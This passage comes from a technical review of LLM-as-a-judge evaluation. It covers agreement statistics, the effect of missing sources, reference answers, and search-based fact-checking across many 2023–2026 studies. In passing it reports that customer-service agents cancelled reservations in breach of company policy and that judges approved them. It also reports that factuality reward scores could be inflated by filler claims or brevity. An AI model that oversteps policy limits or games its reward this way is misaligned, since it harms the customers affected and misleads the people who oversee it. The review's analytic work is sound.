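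Restricted range could make a judge look poor at fluency because current models rarely write badly. Pairwise judging has a similar problem, since agreement also depends on how easy the comparisons are. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70 percent of comparisons between closely matched models and on nearly all comparisons between models of very different strength.

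The rating scale also affects measured agreement. *RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) used language models to revise clinical trials' eligibility criteria, the rules for who may take part. GPT-4o compared each revision with the one the trial had adopted, scoring it from 0 (no overlap) to 4 (fully equivalent) and giving a separate yes-or-no verdict on whether it was acceptable. Ten experts gave 200 ratings across 160 of the revisions. Quadratic-weighted kappa between GPT-4o and the experts was 0.694 on the five-level scale, within the range of 0.531 to 0.823 that the experts reached with each other, but ordinary kappa on the yes-or-no verdicts was 0.292.

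Ro and Abbasi-Asl point out that a binary verdict discards partial agreement. If the judge gives a 3 and the expert a 4, weighted kappa treats this as a small disagreement. With a binary verdict and a pass mark between 3 and 4, the same difference becomes a complete disagreement. The judge's pass mark seems to have been near the top of the scale. It gave 66.5 percent of GPT-4.1's revisions at least a 3 but called only about 4 percent acceptable. Experts with a lower pass mark would often have disagreed with its verdicts even where their scores were close.

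Rare passes probably lowered the binary kappa as well, since the judge accepted no more than 38 percent of any model's revisions. The binary figure is also very imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.286. The statistic changed along with the scale, so the fall from 0.694 to 0.292 doesn't measure how much worse the judge is at yes-or-no decisions. The binary result is still more relevant to anyone who plans to accept or reject revisions on the judge's verdict, because the weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, which don't count in a yes-or-no decision.

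### Ties and chance in a study of 21 judges

In June 2026, Norman and colleagues published a comparison of 21 judges from nine providers, with about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. One was MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues built from open-ended questions and human votes on which of two answers is better. The judges' exact match with these votes ranged from 0.79 to 0.85, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was 0.33 to 0.41 lower than its exact match.

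Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for this gap, can explain only part of it. They put chance agreement at about one third, because a vote can go to the first answer, the second or a tie. At that rate, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, but they report about 0.48. Ties probably explain the difference, because their exact-match figure leaves out comparisons that the human called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If so, a kappa of 0.48 would correspond to about 65 percent agreement across all comparisons.

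The original MT-Bench results fit this explanation. In 2023, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85 percent of comparisons when ties were excluded and 66 percent when they were included. Pairs of people agreed with each other on 81 and 63 percent, respectively. If chance agreement is again one third, the 63 percent agreement between people gives a kappa of about 0.45. The 21 judges' kappas are close to what people achieved with each other on this benchmark, even though they look mediocre.

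The same judges differ far more on JudgeBench, whose labels show which answer is objectively correct, with kappas from 0.27 to 0.88. GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4 have nearly the same kappa on MT-Bench (0.451 and 0.457), but on JudgeBench they score 0.309 and 0.606. A developer who looked only at MT-Bench would miss most of the improvement.

### Failures that remain after correction

Some low scores do reflect a fault in the judge. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far one position's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 12.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, and only 0.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Flash's repeatability was nonetheless 0.988, and Qwen's was even higher. Noise in the human labels cannot cause this bias, because the measurement doesn't use human labels.

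In Im's study of customer-service agents, a judge failed even though errors were common and people mostly agreed. The agents handled 2,160 simulated airline and retail requests from the benchmark tau2-bench, which scores each episode by comparing the final state of a database with the correct state. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same episodes from the conversation and a log of the agent's actions. It gave the same verdict twice on 98.2 percent of episodes but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2 percent. Of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed, the judge passed 929.

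The benchmark's scoring could be wrong, so Im and a colleague also labelled 120 episodes without seeing any automatic verdict. Their kappa with each other was 0.686 on whether the agent had handled the task correctly. When the sample was weighted to represent all the episodes, about 43 percent were incorrect, so passes and fails were close to balanced. Im's figures imply that the judge passed about 97 percent of the correct episodes but caught only about 8 percent of the incorrect ones. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about 0.52, barely above chance, and neither rare errors nor noisy labels can explain that.

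GPT-4.1-mini is a small, older model, but a stronger one did not solve the problem. In 11 of the labelled episodes, the agent changed the database when company policy forbade it, for instance by cancelling a reservation the customer was not entitled to cancel. GPT-4.1-mini passed all 11, and the strongest judge Im tested still passed 6. With the policy document in its prompt, that judge caught all 11, but it also failed most of the episodes the agents had handled correctly.

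## Errors that show only against a source the judge was not given

A judge can assess clarity from the answer alone, but to assess groundedness it must compare the answer with a source, such as a policy, a patient leaflet or a set of search results. Without that source, it can judge clarity accurately and groundedness poorly. Im's strongest judge, for example, missed some of the forbidden database changes until its prompt included the company's policy.

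### What a judge can't work out from the text alone

In the headache example, the answer's 6 grams is ungrounded if the leaflet gives the limit as 4 grams, but grounded if the leaflet misprints it as 6. A judge that sees only the answer has the same input in both cases, so it is equally likely to call the answer grounded in each, though that verdict is right only in the second. A more capable judge would have the same problem without the leaflet.

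The general version of this argument is the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It states that processing a message cannot add information about anything beyond what the message already carried. Let $G$ be whether an answer is grounded, $A$ the text of the answer and $V$ the judge's verdict. If the judge works from the text alone, then

$$I(G;V) \le I(G;A)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the text gives no clue to whether it matches its source, the right-hand side is zero, and no judge can expect a balanced accuracy above 0.5.

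Real answers usually contain some clue to an error, such as a contradiction. A judge can also use facts learned in training, so one that has learned more can do better. But those facts are an unreliable substitute for the source. A judge that had learned the true limit for paracetamol would wrongly mark the answer as ungrounded if the leaflet had the misprint, and training would not supply the contents of an unpublished hospital policy.

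### The same judges with and without the source

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how much the missing material matters, using seven public datasets covering question answering, summarisation, translation, instruction following and arithmetic. In the "informed" condition, the judge received the output and the material the output was supposed to respect. In the "blind" condition, the same judge received the same prompt without that material.

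One example comes from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the errors in answers that language models wrote from supplied material. A user asked what it typically costs to build a second storey onto a house. The system had three retrieved passages and replied that they did not give enough information to say. The answer looks suitably cautious, and the blind judge found nothing wrong with it in any of three runs. When given the passages, the judge pointed out that the first one gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The false claim is about what the passages contain, so knowing about building costs would not have been enough to catch it.

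The clearest results come from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged 1,100 of these claims. The other rows below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash alone.

| Task | Balanced accuracy without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| Claims from LLM-AggreFact, three judges | 0.565 to 0.587 | 0.775 to 0.795 |
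| Sentences in news summaries | 0.565 | 0.769 |
| Answers to short questions | 0.645 | 0.852 |
| Replies in a dialogue | 0.614 | 0.639 |
| Summaries of long documents | 0.689 | 0.700 |

Giving Gemini the document raised balanced accuracy by 0.22. Switching from Gemini to Opus, which costs 10 to 17 times as much, raised it by only 0.012 when neither judge had the document. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that three judges are too few to show that no judge could do better without the document.

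A judge without the source can be too suspicious as well as too lenient. On the news summaries, Gemini without the article flagged 93 percent of the faulty sentences but also 80 percent of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31 percent of the correct sentences, but it also found slightly fewer of the errors. Its instructions were to look for several kinds of defect, which may have encouraged it to find them.

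If missing evidence is the cause, the source should help most with errors that cannot be detected from the text alone. To test this, the researchers sorted 49 error categories by where the evidence for them lies, and then scored the judge. When the evidence was entirely outside the text, giving the judge the source raised the share of errors it found by 21 percentage points on average. When the evidence was entirely inside the text, as with a grammatical mistake, the source lowered that share by 10 points. The correlation between the location of the evidence and the gain was 0.646, but it fell to 0.578 without two sets of translations from English, on which the source made the judge worse.

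The study warrants caution. Its authors all work at one company, Hosho, and they recorded their numerical predictions in advance in a private repository, where outsiders cannot check the dates. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the thresholds they had set, though about 18 more went in the predicted direction. Every attempt to predict results for individual items from information theory failed. The main contrast on LLM-AggreFact met its thresholds and is scored directly from human labels. Some of the RAGTruth results are weaker because they depend on a second model to decide whether the judge's complaint matches a marked error. When that model did the matching, giving the judge the source raised the share of errors found from 65 to 91 percent, but a stricter rule based on quoted text showed no gain.

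Missing material does more damage when a system acts on the judge's complaints. In one test, language models revised 1,080 responses whose requirements a program could check. Before revision, the responses met 84 percent of the requirements. After a round of feedback from a judge that had seen only the responses, they met 70 percent. When the models were told to revise without feedback, the figure was 87 percent. Many developers leave the system prompt out of what the judge sees, though few would hide the whole task. When the judge saw the user's request without the requirements on format and length, its feedback still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points.

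### Which source, and how much of it

Many developers already have a reference answer for each question and might give the judge that instead of the source, but this can lower accuracy when a task has many acceptable answers. On the news summaries, Gemini's balanced accuracy was 0.552 with a human-written reference summary and no article, slightly worse than with neither. With the article alone it was 0.769, and giving Gemini the reference as well lowered it to 0.618 and raised false alarms from 31 to 70 percent. A good summary can include a fact that the reference leaves out, and the judge seems to have marked such facts as errors even when the article confirmed them.

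The reference answer helped when a question had only one right answer. On the short questions in the table, judges given only the reference answer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919, higher than with the source. Giving judges a reference answer for factual tasks is therefore sound advice for questions like the maximum dose of a drug, but not for open-ended summaries.

When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a source belonging to a different question, it made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, up from 12.4 with no source. It also caught more real errors, but probably only because it flagged more text.

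A judge can find most of these errors without the whole source. When researchers gave the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11 percent of the text, it found 90.8 percent of the errors in 166 RAGTruth answers, compared with 92.7 percent with the full source. False complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result did not meet the criterion set in advance. When the judge had the full source and was asked to cite a numbered sentence from it for each complaint, false complaints fell to 2.88 per error-free answer.

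### An incomplete record can hide an error in plain sight

The material a judge receives may have gaps. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) studied this using internet standards. Newer standards often replace older ones, and the publisher keeps an exact index of these replacements. The judges had to decide whether an answer cited a document that was still in force on a given date. They saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, but the researchers had removed any sentence saying that one replaced the other.

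The judges caught 47 or 48 of 48 outdated citations when the prompt included a correct line from the index. A simple lookup would have caught all 48. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the index, so it listed 24 outdated documents as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 citations each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts only | Texts and incomplete index | The same, with a warning that the index is incomplete |
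|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

All four judges had both texts throughout, and all four caught fewer errors with the index than without it. They made no comment on most of the errors they missed. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help them catch the errors they had missed because of the index.

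The warning helped three of the judges, but it also led GPT-5.5 to flag some correct citations. The test included 48 documents that were still correct to cite because a newer document had updated them without replacing them. GPT-5.5 flagged none of these when it relied on the index and 8 after the warning, the same number as when it had only the texts. After the warning, it seems to have ignored the index instead of weighing it against the texts.

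The results cover only 36 distinct replacements, even with a second random deletion, which produced the same drop. Shah and colleagues caution that contracts and regulations may be harder. A new internet standard usually has nearly the same title as the one it replaces, whereas a contract amendment may look nothing like the original. When the titles differed, Claude caught 7 of 15 replacements from the texts and Gemma caught 2.

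### Judges that have the source and still make mistakes

How well a judge uses a source depends partly on how much searching and interpretation the comparison requires. *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests question answering over PDF documents that average 51 pages. Its judge is given a short fact that a person has written down from the relevant page, rather than the document itself, and checks whether a statement in the model's response supports that fact.

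On this task, Qwen3.6-Plus reached a kappa of 0.880 with the human labels, and four other models reached 0.768 to 0.791. The benchmark itself uses a cheaper version that checks several facts at once, with a kappa of 0.827. All five models scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on a still simpler task, judging whether a final answer means the same as a reference answer of about five tokens (roughly, short words or parts of words).

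Comparing a claim with a full document is harder for judges. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) re-evaluated five automatic checkers on the 11 datasets of LLM-AggreFact. Two were OpenAI models, and three belonged to MiniCheck, a family of small models trained to decide whether a document supports a claim. The two best, GPT-4-turbo and a MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters, averaged 76.2 and 77.4 percent balanced accuracy, but they often disagreed about which claims were unsupported. For this comparison, the paper split one dataset into four, making 14 sets in total. On 5 of them, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either checker were flagged by both.

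All five checkers seemed to rely heavily on shared wording. Godbole and Jia measured the share of each claim's two-word sequences that also appeared in the document. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap. They also tended to reject supported claims with little overlap. For the headache answer, such a checker would pass a sentence copied from the leaflet with 4 grams changed to 6, and reject "no more than eight 500-milligram tablets a day", a correct paraphrase of the 4-gram limit.

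Some checkers also have trouble when the evidence is spread across a document. A checker that can read only a short text splits the source into chunks, compares the claim with each one and accepts the claim if any single chunk supports it:

$$\text{verdict}(d, c) = \max_k \, \text{verdict}(d_k, c)$$

Here $c$ is the claim, $d$ is the document, $d_k$ is its $k$-th chunk, and a verdict of 1 means supported. If one chunk gives the size of a tablet and another gives the maximum number of tablets, neither chunk alone supports the claim about grams, and the checker never processes the two together. Godbole and Jia confirmed this problem by making the larger MiniCheck model check documents in chunks. Where the matching words were spread over several chunks, more than 10 percent of its verdicts changed from supported to unsupported on 8 of 11 datasets. Current judges can avoid this problem because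 they can read long documents whole.

The models in that study date from 2024, but scores on LLM-AggreFact have risen only slightly since then. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, list the six best published systems as of November 2026, with averages of 77.8 to 79.5 percent. Their own commercial system, which combines the answers of three models, also averages 79.5 percent. All seven systems score about 90 percent on one of the benchmark's datasets, REVEAL, and about 60 percent on another, ExpertQA.

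GPT-4-turbo already scored about 60 percent on ExpertQA in Godbole and Jia's tests. Since such different systems all get the same low score, the labels may be part of the problem. Godbole and Jia mention evidence that human annotators on a similar benchmark had information that the checkers did not. If that is also true of ExpertQA, its low scores are another case of missing evidence.

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested a current general-purpose model more directly in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*. They gave GPT-6 Sol and five "decision models" 2,675 answers from RAGTruth, along with their sources. A decision model chooses from a fixed set of verdicts and gives a probability for each, without writing any text. GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity's decision model both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7 percent, but Perplexity's model cost less than a hundredth as much.

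GPT-6 Sol missed fewer faulty answers than Perplexity's model (5.9 percent against 31.5 percent) but wrongly flagged more sound ones (28.8 percent against 3.2 percent). If 10 in every 100 answers were faulty, GPT-6 Sol would raise about 9 correct flags and 26 false ones, and Perplexity's model about 7 correct and 3 false. That share of faulty answers is realistic, since Hobbs and Hinson cite hallucination rates of 6.5 to 19.2 percent for the newest models from four leading developers on a document summarisation test.

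*FaithBench* (2024) tested 12 automatic detectors on deliberately difficult cases, using articles whose summaries had often caused detectors to disagree. All 12 had the source, but they scored between 45 and 58 percent. Seven months later, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reported 84.0 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini. GPT-4o rose from 56.3 to 79.5 percent between the two papers, so the improvement did not come only from stronger models. The second paper used FaithJudge, which, according to *GSAR* (2026), also gives the judge examples of hallucinations that people have marked. Those examples probably showed the judge what FaithBench's annotators counted as an error, which it could not learn from the source alone.

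### Small models trained for the comparison

A groundedness check compares only two texts, so it may not need a large model. Researchers have long used entailment models, which test whether one text follows from another. *TRUE* (2022), an early benchmark for such checks, counts only the information in the source, because excluding outside knowledge makes the task better defined.

Small checkers can match much larger models. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), a MiniCheck model scored at least as high as GPT-4o on 8 of the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a checker with 1 billion parameters, trained on about 24,000 examples to write out its reasoning before its verdict. GPT-4o-mini disagreed with about 21 percent of the human labels in the original data, so the developers kept only the examples where it agreed with the human label.

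Small checkers may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. Kumar and colleagues combined the outputs of an entailment model that had no training on their datasets. On RAGTruth, it found 92.7 percent of the errors, compared with 91.5 percent for Gemini, and raised fewer false alarms. On another set of summaries, it wrongly flagged 92 percent of the correct ones, apparently because it treated paraphrase as unsupported. In *FISCAL* (2025), a MiniCheck model judged 71.7 percent of financial claims correctly, and extra training on similar claims raised this to 86.7 percent.

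Errors in peer reviews of scientific papers have been even harder to detect. *PremiseCheck* (2026) tested whether the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model could find factual errors in reviewers' comments by comparing each comment with the paper. Given one comment with an error and one without, the model ranked them correctly 59.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

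## Checking facts from memory, and what search adds

A developer testing a medical chatbot on thousands of open questions won't have a leaflet for each one. The judge of the headache answer may then be given only the question, the answer and the rubric. Whether it catches the 6 grams depends on whether it learned the 4-gram limit in training.

### Recalling, comparing and guessing

To check a claim without a source, a judge has to recall the relevant fact from its training and compare the two. If it recalls nothing, it usually still has to give a verdict, because many judge prompts ask for a score and don't allow "I don't know" as an answer. It then has to guess from cues in the text, such as whether a stated drug dose looks normal.

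Recalling something false is worse than recalling nothing. Let $k$ be the share of claims on which a judge recalls the truth, $u$ the share on which it recalls nothing and guesses, and $m$ the share on which it recalls something false, so that $k + u + m = 1$. When the judge misremembers, it rejects true claims, because they conflict with its belief. It also passes a false claim if the claim contains the same mistake, which happens with probability $s$. In this simple model,

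$$\text{balanced accuracy} = k + \frac{u}{2} + \frac{m(1-s)}{2}$$

A judge that knows 60 percent of the facts and guesses on the other 40 percent scores 0.80 on average. If it instead misremembers half of that 40 percent, and its errors always match those in the text, it scores 0.70. It scores 0 on the misremembered facts, where guessing would score 0.50.

This is why a judge tends to miss errors it would make itself. A false belief that would lead it to write 6 grams also makes 6 grams look right when another model writes it. The overlap $s$ is probably high when the two models learned from similar text, and highest when a model judges its own answers.

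Models differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, asked models 2,104 questions without search. Wikipedia contains all the answers, but the researchers kept only questions that five open models had failed. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4 percent correctly and declined to answer only 1.4 percent. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining about 94 percent of the time. For GPT-5 mini, which declined far more often, the figure was about 20 percent.

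The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports the same measure for newer models on its own questions. In October 2026 it put Claude Opus 5.5 at 50 percent and Gemini 4 Argon at 4 percent, and in November it put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 percent. Both tests measure how models answer questions, not how they judge answers. A model that sensibly declines to answer a question may still have to guess when a judge prompt requires a pass or a fail.

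### Judging questions the judge can and can't answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the link between answering questions and judging answers. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One was about how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench.

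Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked each answer three times. The researchers excluded the 14 percent of answers on which the experts reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then acted as judges, so the researchers knew whether each judge had answered the question correctly. The table shows the judges' agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, when a judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair.

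| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, human reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, its own reference | Could not answer, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
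| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Every judge did much worse on questions it had answered incorrectly itself. A correct reference brought kappa back up on the same questions, so the judges could compare answers once they had a correct one to compare with. This also means that most of the drop can't be explained by those questions being harder for the experts to mark, though they may have been. Skewed labels can't explain the drop either, since every pair contained one right and one wrong answer.

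Having the judge write its own reference first helped on questions it could answer, raising GPT-4o's kappa from 0.78 to 0.86. On questions GPT-4o had failed, it lowered kappa from 0.30 to 0.16. A judge that writes a wrong reference then grades other answers against that error. When marking single answers, the judges also passed more wrong answers from their own model than from the others, especially when they had no reference or had written their own.

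The researchers also gave the judges false references, which people had edited to reach a wrong conclusion while keeping the original style. With all five judges pooled, kappa on the questions GPT-4o could answer was 0.69 with the human references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the false ones. A reference from a different question did little harm, with a kappa of 0.50. The false references mostly led judges to reject correct answers, though a few judges detected the mistake and overruled the reference.

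False references also occur in benchmarks that people use. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 reference answers that MT-Bench supplies for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. But developers may not have to write every reference by hand. References written by GPT-4o and verified by people gave a kappa of 0.61, not far below the 0.69 for human-written ones.

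A modest judge can grade questions it could not answer itself if it has a correct reference answer. *ODSA* (2026) uses DeepSeek V4 Flash, at a low reasoning setting, to grade answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert-written questions. The judge only has to decide whether the final answer matches the reference. The main risk is therefore a wrong reference answer, and some of the exam's original ones were wrong.

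### More recent judges

The judges in *No Free Labels* date from 2024, and newer ones do much better on some kinds of correctness. Each JudgeBench item pairs a right answer with a wrong one to the same question, which tests specialist knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding. The best of Norman and colleagues' 21 judges reached a kappa of 0.88 on it.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, compared 17 judges to find where they still differ. These included GPT-6 Astra, which tied for best on JudgeBench, and JEV, a decision model that writes no reasoning. JEV was within about two points of GPT-6 Astra on chat quality, safety and whether supplied evidence supports an answer, but 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles. Human reviewers sided with GPT-6 Astra on 57 of the 69 JudgeBench pairs on which the two disagreed, and with JEV on one.

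A large part of judging correctness is working out the answer, and stronger reasoning models have become good at that. A judge can redo a calculation or trace a program step by step, but it has to recall a fact like the maximum dose of paracetamol because it can't derive it. The same study also tested LLM judges on long prose with no reference, and every one was confident but near chance.

Asking several judges may not help much. Li and colleagues cite another comparison, by Rao and Callison-Burch, in which three inexpensive LLM judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. This could be because the judges share false beliefs or because the test's labels are wrong.

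In RewardBench 2's factuality subset, the judge picks the best of four answers, so guessing would score 25 percent. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 52.2 percent for the small model Qwen3-8B and 69.1 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Stronger judges are available in 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worse on judging whether an answer follows precise instructions, at 45.0 percent, and better on whether it stays on the question, at 88.6 percent.

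Detailed judging instructions developed from 100 labelled examples raised DeepSeek's factuality score to 84.4 percent without search. They were general advice for the whole subset, so they probably didn't supply many of the missing facts. The model probably already contained some of those facts but hadn't used them to check the answers, or had given other qualities more weight. The examples may also have helped it match the benchmark's labelling criteria. Either way, a low factuality score doesn't prove that a judge model lacks the relevant facts.

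Factual comparisons also become less stable when the answers are close in quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judges each pair of answers in both orders. On factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's two verdicts conflicted on 5.9 percent of pairs when the answers came from six models of varying strength, and on 24.0 percent when one model had written them all. The rate rose on other kinds of question too, so missing knowledge can't be the whole cause. Developers face the harder case when they use a judge to pick the most accurate of several drafts from the same model.

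### Low agreement in a specialist field

A specialist subject can lower agreement on every dimension, including those that don't mention facts. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) describes GER-Eval, a test in which five models scored texts with rubrics written by people and with rubrics the models wrote themselves. With the human rubrics and no examples, the models' correlations with human scores were 0.77 to 0.81 on everyday dialogue, 0.24 to 0.55 on news summaries and −0.09 to 0.30 on summaries of biomedical papers.

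The judges didn't agree with each other on the biomedical summaries either. With a rubric written by Llama, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79 for the coherence of dialogue but 0.03 for the coherence of the summaries. For the summaries' accuracy, alpha was 0.00.

Siro and colleagues conclude that LLM judges become less reliable when scoring requires factual knowledge. The drop is large, but the study doesn't isolate the need for factual knowledge as the cause. The human raters scored the biomedical summaries for readability, coherence, redundancy and informativeness, not for factuality, and the judges' agreement on clarity was as poor as on accuracy. The scoring prompt, as the study describes it, contains the task, the criterion and the summary but not the original paper, so missing evidence may also have contributed. All five judges date from 2024.

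### Splitting a text into claims and looking each one up

The usual fix is to replace recall with search. A system splits the text into separate claims. The headache answer might yield "paracetamol can treat a headache", "the maximum dose in 24 hours is 6 grams" and a dozen others. The system then searches for evidence on each claim, judges the claim against what it finds, and combines the verdicts into a score. This turns a factuality check into a series of groundedness checks, with the added risk that the search finds nothing or a bad source.

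FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, checked each claim in a biography against Wikipedia and reported the share that Wikipedia supported. In 2024, Wei and colleagues extended the idea with SAFE, in which a language model writes Google queries for each claim and reasons over the results. SAFE agreed with crowdworkers on 72 percent of about 16,000 claims. When the researchers examined 100 of the disagreements, they agreed with SAFE on 76.

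The score also depends on how the system combines its verdicts on individual claims. If the score is the share of true claims, an answer about headaches with 19 true claims and one dangerous dose gets 95 percent. If the system instead fails any answer with a claim judged false, it can reject many answers that are entirely true. A checker that passes 95 percent of true claims would pass an answer with 20 true claims only $0.95^{20}$, or 36 percent, of the time, assuming its errors are independent.

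The share of claims that are true is also easy to inflate. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined several scores that developers use as rewards to train models to be more factual. FactGRPO rose with the number of filler claims in a response because it weighted factuality much more than relevance. FAITH rewarded brevity. KnowRL looked up Wikipedia pages by title, so its factuality check had no effect on ordinary questions, which don't come with a page title. These rewards could rise without the model becoming more accurate.

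In 2025, researchers began giving general-purpose judges these tools. Findeis and colleagues gave a judge web search and the ability to run code, which improved its verdicts in many cases but not all. TIR-Judge used reinforcement learning to train small judges to write and run code while judging. On pairwise comparisons, those judges beat comparable ones that reasoned without tools by up to 7.7 percent. Running code helps with mathematics, programming and checks such as counting words, but it doesn't supply facts about the world.

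Models still make mistakes when they can search. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 1,884 difficult questions with the same search engine, and the models answered between 60.0 and 83.8 percent of them correctly. Many of the questions require several steps, such as finding the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. A judge checking an answer to such a question has to solve the same search problem. Comparing these scores with those from the memory test wouldn't show how much search adds, because the two tests use different questions.

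### How well judges use the evidence they have

Even after a successful search, the judge has to read the evidence correctly. Cheng and colleagues tested this by giving candidate judges the source document and asking whether it supported the whole answer, using 320 long answers that people had already rated. The published scores imply that 68 of the answers were unsupported and 252 were supported.

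| Judge | Unsupported answers caught | Supported answers passed | Raw accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, original prompt | 10 | 249 | 80.9% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5, original prompt | 19 | 234 | 79.1% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, revised prompt | 33 | 210 | 75.9% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5, revised prompt | 46 | 183 | 71.6% | 0.70 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the leaderboard's original judges, had the highest raw accuracy but missed 58 of the 68 unsupported answers. A judge that passed every answer would have been 78.8 percent accurate. GPT-5 with the revised prompt caught far more errors but rejected 69 supported answers. The leaderboard now averages GPT-5's scores with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

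The same researchers validated a judge that checked answers about images for contradictions with a short list of relevant facts, which people had written for each question. It caught 78.3 percent of the answers that contained a contradiction and passed 82.3 percent of the rest, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.80. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the higher score with a short list of facts is one more reason to judge claims one at a time, with a few relevant passages for each.

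### Will stronger models know enough?

Leading models in late 2026 recall far more facts than GPT-4o did in 2024, so search is probably a temporary fix for some facts. A current judge should be able to check the standard paracetamol limit from memory, and the best scores on JudgeBench show that judges now do well on questions whose answers they can work out.

But the models being judged also improve. A stronger writer makes fewer errors, and the remaining errors are more likely to be ones an equally strong judge would also make. In the formula above, $k$ rises, but $s$ may rise too. The judge needs to know things the writer doesn't, and more general knowledge doesn't guarantee that.

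Even a strong judge can get recent facts wrong if it relies on memory. If a regulator lowered the paracetamol limit after the judge's training ended, the judge would pass answers with the old limit and reject answers with the new one. This is the misremembering case, in which the judge does worse than chance. Search fixes this if the new guidance ranks above the old pages.

Judges with web search still often disagree on disputed facts. Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested five leading systems with web search, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each system rated 997 claims that users had submitted to a fact-checking site, using a five-level scale from "True" to "False". All five gave the same verdict on only 37 percent of claims. They were not unanimous on 75 percent of health claims, compared with 54 percent of history claims.

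The study has no correct verdicts to compare with, but its counts limit how accurate the systems could have been. Even if the most common verdict had always been right, the five systems would have averaged at most 77 percent accuracy. Much of the disagreement was mild. On 40 percent of claims, the verdicts were only one level apart, such as "True" and "Mostly True". On 3 percent, one system answered "True" and another "False". The systems gave 76 percent of their verdicts a confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10, so a developer couldn't simply use low confidence to choose which claims a person should check. The lead author runs the fact-checking site, which has a commercial interest in such disagreement.

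Search can also return someone else's verdict on a claim instead of evidence. Jordanov and colleagues tried to block the fact-checking site from the results, but in 10 runs a system still cited the site's ruling on the claim it was checking.

Local and specialist rules are hard for a different reason: little text about them exists. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored 70 to 74 points on the knowledge test, where the examiners expected more than 90 percent, and an LLM judge's grades differed substantially from the examiners'. Newer models have probably learned more Polish law, and search could find much of the rest, but neither helps with rules that were never published.

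## When polish or an overall impression replaces the named quality

A judge can have the right source in its prompt, or know the right fact, and still give a false answer full marks for factuality. This may partly explain why general advice alone improved DeepSeek-V4-Flash's factual comparisons. Without that advice, the model may have been partly scoring something easier to judge than factuality.

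A judge may treat the headache answer's clear steps, tidy formatting and confident tone as signs that the 6-gram limit is correct. Or, through a halo effect, the factuality score may reflect the judge's overall impression of the answer. In both cases, the content quality score looks sound because the answer is well written, and the factuality score matches it.

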